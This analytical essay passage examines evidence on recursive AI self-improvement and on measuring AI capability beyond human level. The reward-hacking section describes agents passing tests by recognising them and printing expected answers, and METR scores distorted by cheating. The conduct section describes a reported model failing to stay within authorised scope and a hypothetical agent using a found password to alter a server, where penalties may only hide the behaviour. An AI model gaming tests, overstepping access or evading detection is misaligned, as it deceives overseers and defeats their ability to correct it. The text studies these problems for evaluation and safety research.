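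In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced one of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that edits its own program. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that lets the model run commands and change files. It improves this software but leaves the model's weights fixed.

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
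2. Give a language model the records of tasks that the agent failed, and ask it to diagnose a weakness and propose a new feature.
3. Have the agent edit its own code to add the feature.
4. Test the new version on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds of editing, the score on a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software faults, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, which is expensive for 80 rounds but far less than the cost of training a large model.

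The archive matters because a version with a mediocre score may still lead to a good one. When the developers removed the archive, so that each new version had to build on the latest, the results were worse. The results were also worse when the agent that made the edits stayed the same throughout. The second result is better evidence of recursive self-improvement, since it suggests that better programming agents were also better at improving themselves.

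The improvements came from both understanding and testing. Many of the changes were sensible repairs, such as viewing only part of a file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The agent could find them because its software is ordinary code that it can read. It couldn't tell in advance which repairs would raise its score, so it tested them. The improvements also worked with other language models, which would be surprising if they had depended on a peculiarity of one model's weights.

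The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites readable code and leaves the opaque network unchanged, so it is poor evidence that an agent could rewrite its own network. Zhou and colleagues describe a later system, Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the agent proposing the changes, but that agent is readable code too. SEAL changes a network's weights but does not produce a readable account of them.

Tests take less work than proofs but guarantee less. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about the last three digits of a binary number. The true rule is "answer 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1". A wrong rule is "answer with the third digit from the end".

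| Number | In binary | True rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

A program that had learned the wrong rule would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Someone who knows what kinds of rule are possible can pick tests that show which one the program learned. Lu proves that no general procedure can supply that knowledge for arbitrary programs, but notes that this does not limit practical improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had no guarantee about tasks outside their tests, but people who improve software by hand have no such guarantee either.

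### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires more than tests. They start with the mathematician John von Neumann, who noticed in the late 1940s that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can produce descendants at least as complex. He thought machines above a critical size could do the same. His design for a self-reproducing machine had a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints, a controller, and a blueprint of all three.

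Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, with simulation in place of reproduction. Their self-improving program works as follows:

1. It reconstructs its own complete source code from a stored description.
2. It simulates that code for a limited number of steps, *T*.
3. It evaluates the result.
4. It outputs a modified version of its code, which runs next.

A program can produce a complete description of its own code without storing a description that contains itself. It stores a description of the rest of its code and uses it twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result from 1938, guarantees that such programs exist.

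The paper's introspection threshold conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a stored description of itself that it can expand into its full source code. The argument assumes that the system is self-contained, meaning that nobody supplies it with its own code, and that it computes each change itself. Suppose it can then make any chosen edit to any part of its code and leave the rest as it was. One such edit is to change nothing, and to output the result, the system has to produce its entire source code. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system has to store a description and expand it.

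Under these assumptions, a system doesn't need this structure if it gets its code from outside or if its changes are blind mutations. Zhang and colleagues regard both kinds of system as below the threshold, the first because it still depends on outside help and the second because nothing directs its changes.

The first exception is so common that the conjecture has little bearing on premise 5. Developers keep a model's weights and training code as files, and they can give an agent access to both. The agent would then depend on outside information, as human engineers do when they look things up. This would make it less autonomous in the paper's sense but would not affect how well its changes worked.

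As with the worm's wiring map, a complete description isn't an explanation, so a program could meet the formal condition without containing an explanation of why it is good at chess. If anything, the conjecture suggests that a complete description matters more than an explanation.

Another theorem in the paper is that such a program can turn itself into any program. In the proof, the program goes through all possible texts in order of length until it reaches the right one. To reach a particular text of 1,000 bits, it would have to go through about 2^1000, or 10^301, others. So although no part of the program is permanently protected from change, the theorem doesn't show that the program could find a useful change in a practical amount of time.

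The paper also proves that no procedure can decide for every possible modification whether it is an improvement. The same limit applies to human programmers, who have still improved a great deal of software.

Zhang and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether today's language models have crossed the threshold. After reviewing experiments, they judge that these models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They also acknowledge that crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee better performance. The conjecture is best read as a claim about what complete independence would require, and an AI system can help build a better system long before it is completely independent.

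### AI systems that search for better methods

An AI researcher doesn't need access to its own weights at all. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by combining language models with an evolutionary archive. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

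1. It picks some earlier programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt, with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program.
4. The archive stores the promising versions for later prompts.

This is guided search despite the evolutionary archive, because a language model trained on a great deal of code proposes changes that at least make sense.

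One of the resulting programs assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres and recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 7 × 7 = 49.

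AlphaEvolve improved code that a compiler had already optimised, making a widely used attention calculation about 32 per cent faster. Chiang wrote in 2021 that all later progress in compilers had come from human programmers. In this case, a language model did part of that work, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring function.

The 1 per cent saving creates a feedback loop, since Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini, but the loop is very weak. If every round saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and later savings would probably be harder to find. AlphaEvolve did not need to understand Gemini's weights, because the code it changed performs a known calculation. A program can check that the answer is still right and measure how long it took.

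Searching for a new architecture is closer to improving the network itself. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose an architecture, write its code, train a small version and analyse the result. It started from a recent attention design and a collection of findings from research papers. It ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers counted 106 of its designs as improvements on the best existing ones of that kind.

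They also had a language model trace where the ideas in each design came from. In the 106 successful designs, a little under half of the ideas came from the research papers, about 45 per cent came from the system's analysis of its own earlier experiments, and only about 7 per cent seemed to be original. Across all the designs, analysis accounted for about 38 per cent. This suggests that learning from its own results helped the system more than originality did, although a language model's labels are weak evidence of where an idea came from.

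The title of that paper overstates its results. The tests used networks with at most a few hundred million weights, and an architecture that does well at that size may do worse at the size of commercial models. ASI-Arch did have far more freedom than the early architecture searches, though, because it could write new components instead of choosing from a fixed set.

Yang argues in *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) that AI systems can search through more ways of training a network than human researchers could by hand. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a study by Chenglei Si, Yang and others, language models proposed changes to training methods, and an automated system implemented and tested them. Within ten rounds, the search reduced the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Human volunteers in a public contest on a similar task had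 already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3, so the result shows useful but not superhuman research ability.

The same study rewarded a model for proposing ideas that worked. The average quality of its ideas rose, but the best ones didn't get better, because the model settled on simple changes that were likely to succeed. Tests can show which ideas work, but a system that learns only to pass them may stop trying ambitious ones.

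In all these cases, the language model has a rough understanding of code and published research, like the engine builder who knows about pistons but not about quantum effects. Testing then determines which changes are kept. This approach may achieve a lot, because much of human progress is also incremental. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and they attribute this mostly to many small changes that add up.

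### How much of AI research AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

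No outsider has confirmed these figures, and Anthropic acknowledges it used its own models for the index's ratings. The company also sells the model it is rating. The rise is still too large to dismiss, but neither number measures how much faster research has become.

AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up research only modestly. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project, and choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting them takes the other 60. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4 + 60 = 64 per cent of the original time, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only 1.67 times as fast. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which could be true even if Claude wrote most of the code.

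A test by outside researchers suggests that AI agents have less trouble running experiments than producing research that specialists would accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, but did not ask them to explain a network's weights. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

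Genewein and colleagues count recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger scale, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI systems working together. Recursive improvement can be partial, as when a model writes or selects better training data for its successor while people do everything else. Genewein and colleagues think this is probably already happening.

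The speed of such a loop would depend on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all the research, their first doubling in ability takes a year, and each doubling lets them work twice as fast. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on, so any number of doublings would take less than two years in total. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty, and ability doubles once a year. If the work grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

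Like Thorstad, Genewein and colleagues regard sustained growth of the first kind as a strong assumption. They add that nobody knows when such growth would slow in AI research, because automation of the field has only just begun. Sceptics therefore have good reasons to doubt an explosion, but those reasons concern the cost of experiments and the difficulty of finding ideas, and would apply just as much if researchers perfectly understood every weight in the network.

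## Measuring improvement beyond human level

Even if experiments were free, developers who improve networks by keeping what works would still need a measure that gives the better variant the better score. Both sides tend to assume that developers will have such a measure, perhaps because it was easy to find one in cases such as Chinchilla, whose developers could compare its exam answers with an answer key.

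Someone who knows the answers to a test has to write its answer key, which is easy enough while networks are worse than the people testing them. Once a network is better than every available expert, the experts may reject a correct answer because they can't follow it, or accept a persuasive mistake. Measuring prediction error seems to require no expert, since predictions are checked against the actual next word of a text, but it gives a network no credit for a proof that nobody has written.

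### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In some tasks, people can recognise work that they couldn't have done themselves, so they can keep selecting for better work after a system has overtaken them. A beginner at chess can see which of two grandmasters wins, even if he can't tell whose moves are better. A dispatcher can measure a van's route more easily than find a short one. Programmers can run code against tests, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language.

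Improvement in strategy takes longer to measure. Suppose two AI systems advise companies on whether to enter new markets, and one is right 60 per cent of the time while the other is right 50 per cent. A developer would need nearly 400 decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Two chess programs can play 400 games overnight, but it may take years to learn whether a decision about a market was right.

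Research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on, is even harder to measure, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. A system trained on experts' grades of research plans learns to write plans that look sensible to experts, which may not help much if its best ideas would strike them as odd.

### AlphaZero

The clearest case of engineering by result going past human level is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described the method in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*:

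1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using a network that estimates which moves are promising and who will probably win.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the result and to the moves that the search preferred.
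4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. No person had to judge its moves. The test also got harder as the network improved, because the network trained by playing against itself.

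AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that a system can't pass human level unless people can evaluate its individual decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about open-ended work. The rules of chess define winning completely, and a computer can play out a game in seconds. Nobody has such rules for running a company, and a program trained in a simulated company would learn whatever works in the simulation, even if it might fail in a real company. Two copies of a system could argue about strategy without getting any new information about which plan would work.

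### Running out of questions

Outside games, developers mostly rely on fixed tests, which stop being useful once models can answer nearly every question. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. This test can't measure any further improvement, though the next model may be much better at mathematics.

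Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, which led to the corrected set. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale, where one wrong answer in the key can decide which of two models ranks higher.

OpenAI turned to unsolved problems after its existing mathematics tests saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Such a test is hard to saturate, but there is no answer key for checking the results.

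OpenAI had already met this difficulty in February, when it tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by specialists and small enough for experts to read every attempt. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish in such work without expert review. OpenAI thought at least five of its attempts were probably right, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one it had been confident about was wrong.

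Mathematicians can't check all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts, or at least not quickly. Within a day of releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, the work is still extraordinary, but nobody can yet score it accurately.

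Even an accurate count would be hard to compare with other results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the model's claimed solutions covered 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent, whereas an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45 per cent. The rate depends on which problems the company chooses, so a lower one doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures too, which would let outsiders judge how hard the problems were.

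### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These results come closest to a game of chess, since Lean will reject an invalid proof however clever its author. Checking can also take less time than discovery. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

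Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. If a translator accidentally restricted a theorem about fluids to fluids at rest, Lean would accept a trivial proof. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original questions.

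The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a theorem that a schoolchild could check. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem, that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, is true. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

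Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

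This is a bigger problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper than for anyone measuring capability, since the valid Lean proof also came from an AI system. But most of the October results have no Lean proof. In late October OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, which makes for slow feedback for anyone trying to improve a model.

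### Reward hacking

A flawed measure does more harm when developers train on it. Suppose a developer gives two programming agents the same 100 tasks, checks their work with automatic tests, and keeps the agent that passes on more tasks. The first agent solves 60 tasks properly. The second solves 50 properly and passes on another 20 by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. The second agent scores 70, so the developer keeps it even though it is worse at programming.

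Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. It doesn't require any intent to deceive. A variant's score is its real ability plus the error in the measure, and selection favours an increase in either. If real ability gets harder to improve while loopholes remain, more of the apparent progress will come from exploiting them. Gradient descent has the same weakness and can exploit a loophole more efficiently than blind search.

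*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes two cases from other researchers' work. In one, a model trained on its own judgements accepted more and more of its answers, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In the other, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a finished model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR reported time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

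Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 40, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if those attempts are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. No rule is obviously right, because the model might have solved some of those 30 tasks honestly. METR had also warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher time horizon estimates would be doubtful even without cheating.

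### The audit of self-improvement claims

Recursive self-improvement is especially vulnerable to bad measures, because each round builds on whatever the last round selected. To examine how well researchers had tested their claims, Chen and colleagues found 114 studies, posted up to 17 October 2026, that built and tested a self-improving system. Ninety of these described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

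| Test | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| The final system, on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| A method without self-improvement, given the same resources | 33 of 90 |
| Two or more complete runs of the process, each with its own evaluation | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later improvers, from the same start with the same resources | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better improver |

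The first row matters because a process can appear to improve steadily without improving at all. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, all useless, and keeps any version that beats the best score so far. If each score varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the system will accept about four changes on average and show an apparent gain of about 7.5 points. A fresh test would show no gain on average. Real systems don't fit these assumptions exactly, but anyone who reports the best of many noisy scores should expect to overstate the gain somewhat.

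The last row concerns the claim specific to recursive improvement, that the part of the system that proposes changes (the improver) has itself got better. Rising scores can't establish this, because the system being improved changes too. For example, two programs might both score zero, yet any improver could add 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. An early improver that worked on the first program would then look far worse than a later one that worked on the second, even if the two improvers were equally good.

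The remedy is to give both improvers identical copies of the same system. One study did this with MetaRSI and found that the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is direct evidence of recursion, though over a very short stretch. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with an unchanging editor is less direct evidence, because the two runs soon had different agents to improve. It shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but not how good the later improver was.

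The audit is a reason to discount the published record as evidence that improvement compounds, but it gives no reason to think that most of these systems don't work, because it counts missing tests rather than failed ones. Testing practice may be improving, since 66 per cent of the studies posted from September 2026 used untouched tasks, compared with 46 per cent of earlier ones.

### AI systems as judges

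If people can't judge superhuman work unaided, AI systems may be able to help them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested one way in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed the quotations, so the judges had some evidence they could rely on. However, these judges lacked only the text, and people who can't follow the arguments may be much harder to help.

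The Navier–Stokes proof is an example with harder material. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies between one lemma and its Lean version, it found the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds and pointed to the lines responsible. They had told it which lemma worried them, so it didn't have to search the whole proof. Even so, the same job could have taken a specialist far longer, and the specialists could check the answer once they knew where to look.

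The audit is a less encouraging example, because Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for their own first reading. A person then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which judgement was the human's. The third reader sided with the human 174 times. On the most important measure, whether a study had tested on untouched tasks, the assistant was too generous. It recorded 66 per cent of the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the audit as having done so, and the final figure was 41 per cent. Nobody individually reviewed most of the codes outside the sample, so the table above probably makes the field look better than it is.

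Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose training has raised a system's score by 10 points solely by exploiting one judge's bias toward long answers. A second judge with half that bias will show a gain of 5 points even though the system has not improved. In the self-play study, models from other families accepted many of the same false answers.

However, developers may not need a judge for every kind of task. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI could soon manage International Mathematical Olympiad problems, because nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training. The next month, OpenAI said an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's problems, based on grading by three former medallists. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that OpenAI described it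 as a general reasoning model without special training for the Olympiad. That suggests skills can transfer from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are harder to check. OpenAI kept the details of its training secret, so outsiders can't tell how much transferred. A proof is also still much easier to grade than a ten-year plan.

I think this gives sceptics a better argument than opacity does. Developers can select only for what somebody or something can recognise, and superintelligence by definition includes work that people can't easily judge. But this argument depends on good measures being scarce, and their supply has grown as AI systems have learned to write formal proofs and find errors. It is no reason to expect progress in mathematics or programming to stop at human level, and progress in those two fields is most of what a developer needs to build the next system.

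### Capability without chosen conduct

Developers can measure a system's capability well and still fail to build it "deliberately" in the third sense, which requires choosing what the system will try to do. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

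Ordinary training can easily reinforce unauthorised access. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent instead uses a password it found to change the server. If she checks only whether the program now works, the agent gets full reward, and training makes that behaviour more likely. Penalising the unauthorised access she detects may only make it harder to detect, which is the usual worry about training against a detector.

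OpenAI evidently detected the bad conduct in GPT-6.1 Astra, but that didn't give the company a reliable way to remove it before the planned release. OpenAI failed to get the conduct it wanted from a capable system. Sceptics can't count this as a failure to engineer capability, since getting round a restriction often takes skill.

Conduct is also harder to test, because rare failures matter more. A model that solves 99 per cent of its problems is very useful, but an agent that oversteps its authority 1 per cent of the time may be unusable. Even if an agent behaved perfectly in 1,000 tests, we could rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If people used it a million times a day, there could still be as many as 3,000 violations a day. The calculation also assumes that everyday use resembles the tests and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Someone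 who understood how the network chooses its actions could check directly whether its behaviour would stay the same, so opacity hinders the testing of conduct more than it hinders the engineering of capability.

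## The comparison with engineering superintelligent humans

Developers can test a network a thousand times, change it and test it again, which nobody can do with a person. Sceptics still often support the argument from opacity by pointing out that people have never engineered a superintelligent human. They make this comparison in three ways, which need separate answers.

### A genome that people can read

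The simplest version of the comparison is jpaulson's point that people can read their own DNA but haven't used it to make themselves smarter. A commenter on *The first AI probably won’t be very smart* replied that write access matters more than read access. People will probably never be able to rewrite their own brains, whereas an AI system could probably get access to its own files. The same commenter added that DNA is the source code of the robot that builds a brain, not of the brain itself. Changing an adult's DNA would therefore come after most of the brain had been built, like correcting a training program after the training run has finished.

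Another commenter said that someone who altered a few letters of human DNA would need years to see whether the resulting person was more intelligent, while a programmer can compile and run a new version much sooner. This commenter agreed with the sceptics about opacity, calling DNA really bad source code that biologists find almost unreadable.

People may have failed to improve themselves because they can't understand their DNA, because they can't change it, or because they can't test changes quickly. The failure is evidence for premise 2 only if the lack of understanding caused it, since that is the only one of these obstacles that clearly applies to neural networks too.

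### Raising an IQ from 70 to 100

Ted Chiang's version of the comparison, in *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, is about people raising each other's intelligence. Many people have an IQ of 130 and fewer have one of 160, but Chiang says none of them has been able to raise anyone else's from 70 to 100. If a clever enough person could increase intelligence, this should be one of the easier cases. He adds that nobody can increase the intelligence of animals either.

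Doctors have done something very close to this for children with phenylketonuria. These children can't break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, so it builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain. Without treatment, most end up with an IQ below 50. In 1953, Horst Bickel and colleagues reported that a diet low in phenylalanine helped. Children who start it in their first weeks now usually grow up with an IQ in the normal range.

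Iodine deficiency is a much more common cause of low intelligence. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that the developing brain depends on. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid, and weren't trying to make anyone more intelligent. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil later used recruits' assignment to the US Army's more selective air forces as a stand-in for their test scores. They estimated that iodised salt had raised IQ by about 15 points, half the distance from 70 to 100, in the quarter of the population with the least iodine.

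Chiang could reply that these treatments prevent a loss. They do very little for an adult whose brain is already damaged, and they only bring people up to an ordinary level. Nobody knows how to raise a healthy adult's IQ from 130 to 160, so a narrower version of his claim still holds. The two treatments also depended on understanding to different degrees. The diet for phenylketonuria came from knowing what was poisoning the brain, which fits premise 2, while iodised salt improved intelligence as a side effect.

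The psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for their ability to learn a maze in the 1920s and 1930s. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and likewise those that made the most. After seven generations, the two groups' error scores hardly overlapped. Later experiments found that the "bright" rats weren't consistently better at other tasks, so Tryon had improved their maze performance more than their general intelligence. AI developers who train on a narrow measure have the same problem.

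### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

The third version is about designing a mind from scratch. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, argued that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He concluded that a single brain can't do this and only a civilisation can, using books, mathematics, computers and the work of countless people. By his argument, a superhuman AI couldn't design a better AI on its own either.

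Chollet's argument gives little support to premise 5, because he accepts that civilisation may eventually create AI more intelligent than any one person. He disputes that such an AI would then far surpass everyone by improving itself.

Chollet also argues that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, which they don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that humans are too similar for comparisons between them to reveal much about other minds. Suppose a complex new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each one. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities therefore have to be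 nearly universal in a species, and people differ only in the details. Someone who judged the limits of intelligence from the cleverest chimpanzees would wrongly conclude that no primate could build a rocket.

Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. No human working alone could reinvent Go strategy and beat the best professionals, who learn from many generations of earlier players. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days of playing against itself. This refutes any general rule that a single system can't overtake what a civilisation has learned. But like AlphaZero's results, it is weak evidence about open-ended work such as designing AI systems. Yudkowsky says he is only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an intelligence explosion.

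Yudkowsky's chess example is less persuasive. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who chose their moves together online, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. But Kasparov had studied the games of earlier masters all his life, so he had the help of civilisation too.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that people who changed history usually had advantages besides intelligence. But he thought scientific progress had accelerated because scientists use earlier advances to make new ones. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real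 one. If so, AI systems could improve AI even if no single system designed a mind better than its own.

### Predicting intelligence from thousands of variants

People's genomes differ in millions of places, and geneticists call each difference a variant. A 2022 study by Aysu Okbay and colleagues compared the DNA of about 3 million people and found 3,952 variants associated with years of schooling. Each copy of one of these variants was typically associated with only a week or two of extra schooling. Intelligence is also associated with many variants that each have a small effect, and researchers don't know how most of them affect the brain.

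Researchers can still add up the variants' effects. To calculate a polygenic score, they multiply the estimated effect of one copy of each variant by the number of copies a person has, then add the results. Suppose three variants have effects of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 IQ points per copy, and someone has two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third. Her score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4 IQ points. A real score uses many thousands of variants.

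Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit close to one that does. Parents usually pass on the two together, so the score can still be used to choose between embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis first written in 2016, therefore counts it as an advantage of selection that nobody needs to know which variants are the causes. Parents who used such a score would be engineering by result, since they could reasonably expect an improvement without knowing the mechanism.

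Polygenic scores are less accurate for choosing among embryos than they first appear. *What do polygenic scores really predict* (Lin, 2026) reports that they explain up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, but most studies compare unrelated people. If a genetic variant happens to be more common in wealthy families, it will predict success at school even if it does nothing to cause it. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same family, so only the part of the score that predicts differences between siblings is useful.

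### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, their expected gain over choosing at random is

(expected maximum of *n* draws) × (genetic spread among siblings) × (accuracy of the predictor).

The expected maximum is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

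The spread follows from how children inherit genes. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, so its variance is 15² = 225. If genes account for half of this, the genetic variance is 112.5. About half of the genetic variance is among siblings rather than between families, which leaves 56.25, or a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real genetic values among siblings. If it is 0.3, an embryo whose score is one standard deviation above its siblings' average has a real genetic value that is, on average, only 0.3 standard deviations above theirs.

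With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 IQ points. With a predictor accuracy of 0.3, the gain is about 3.5 points.

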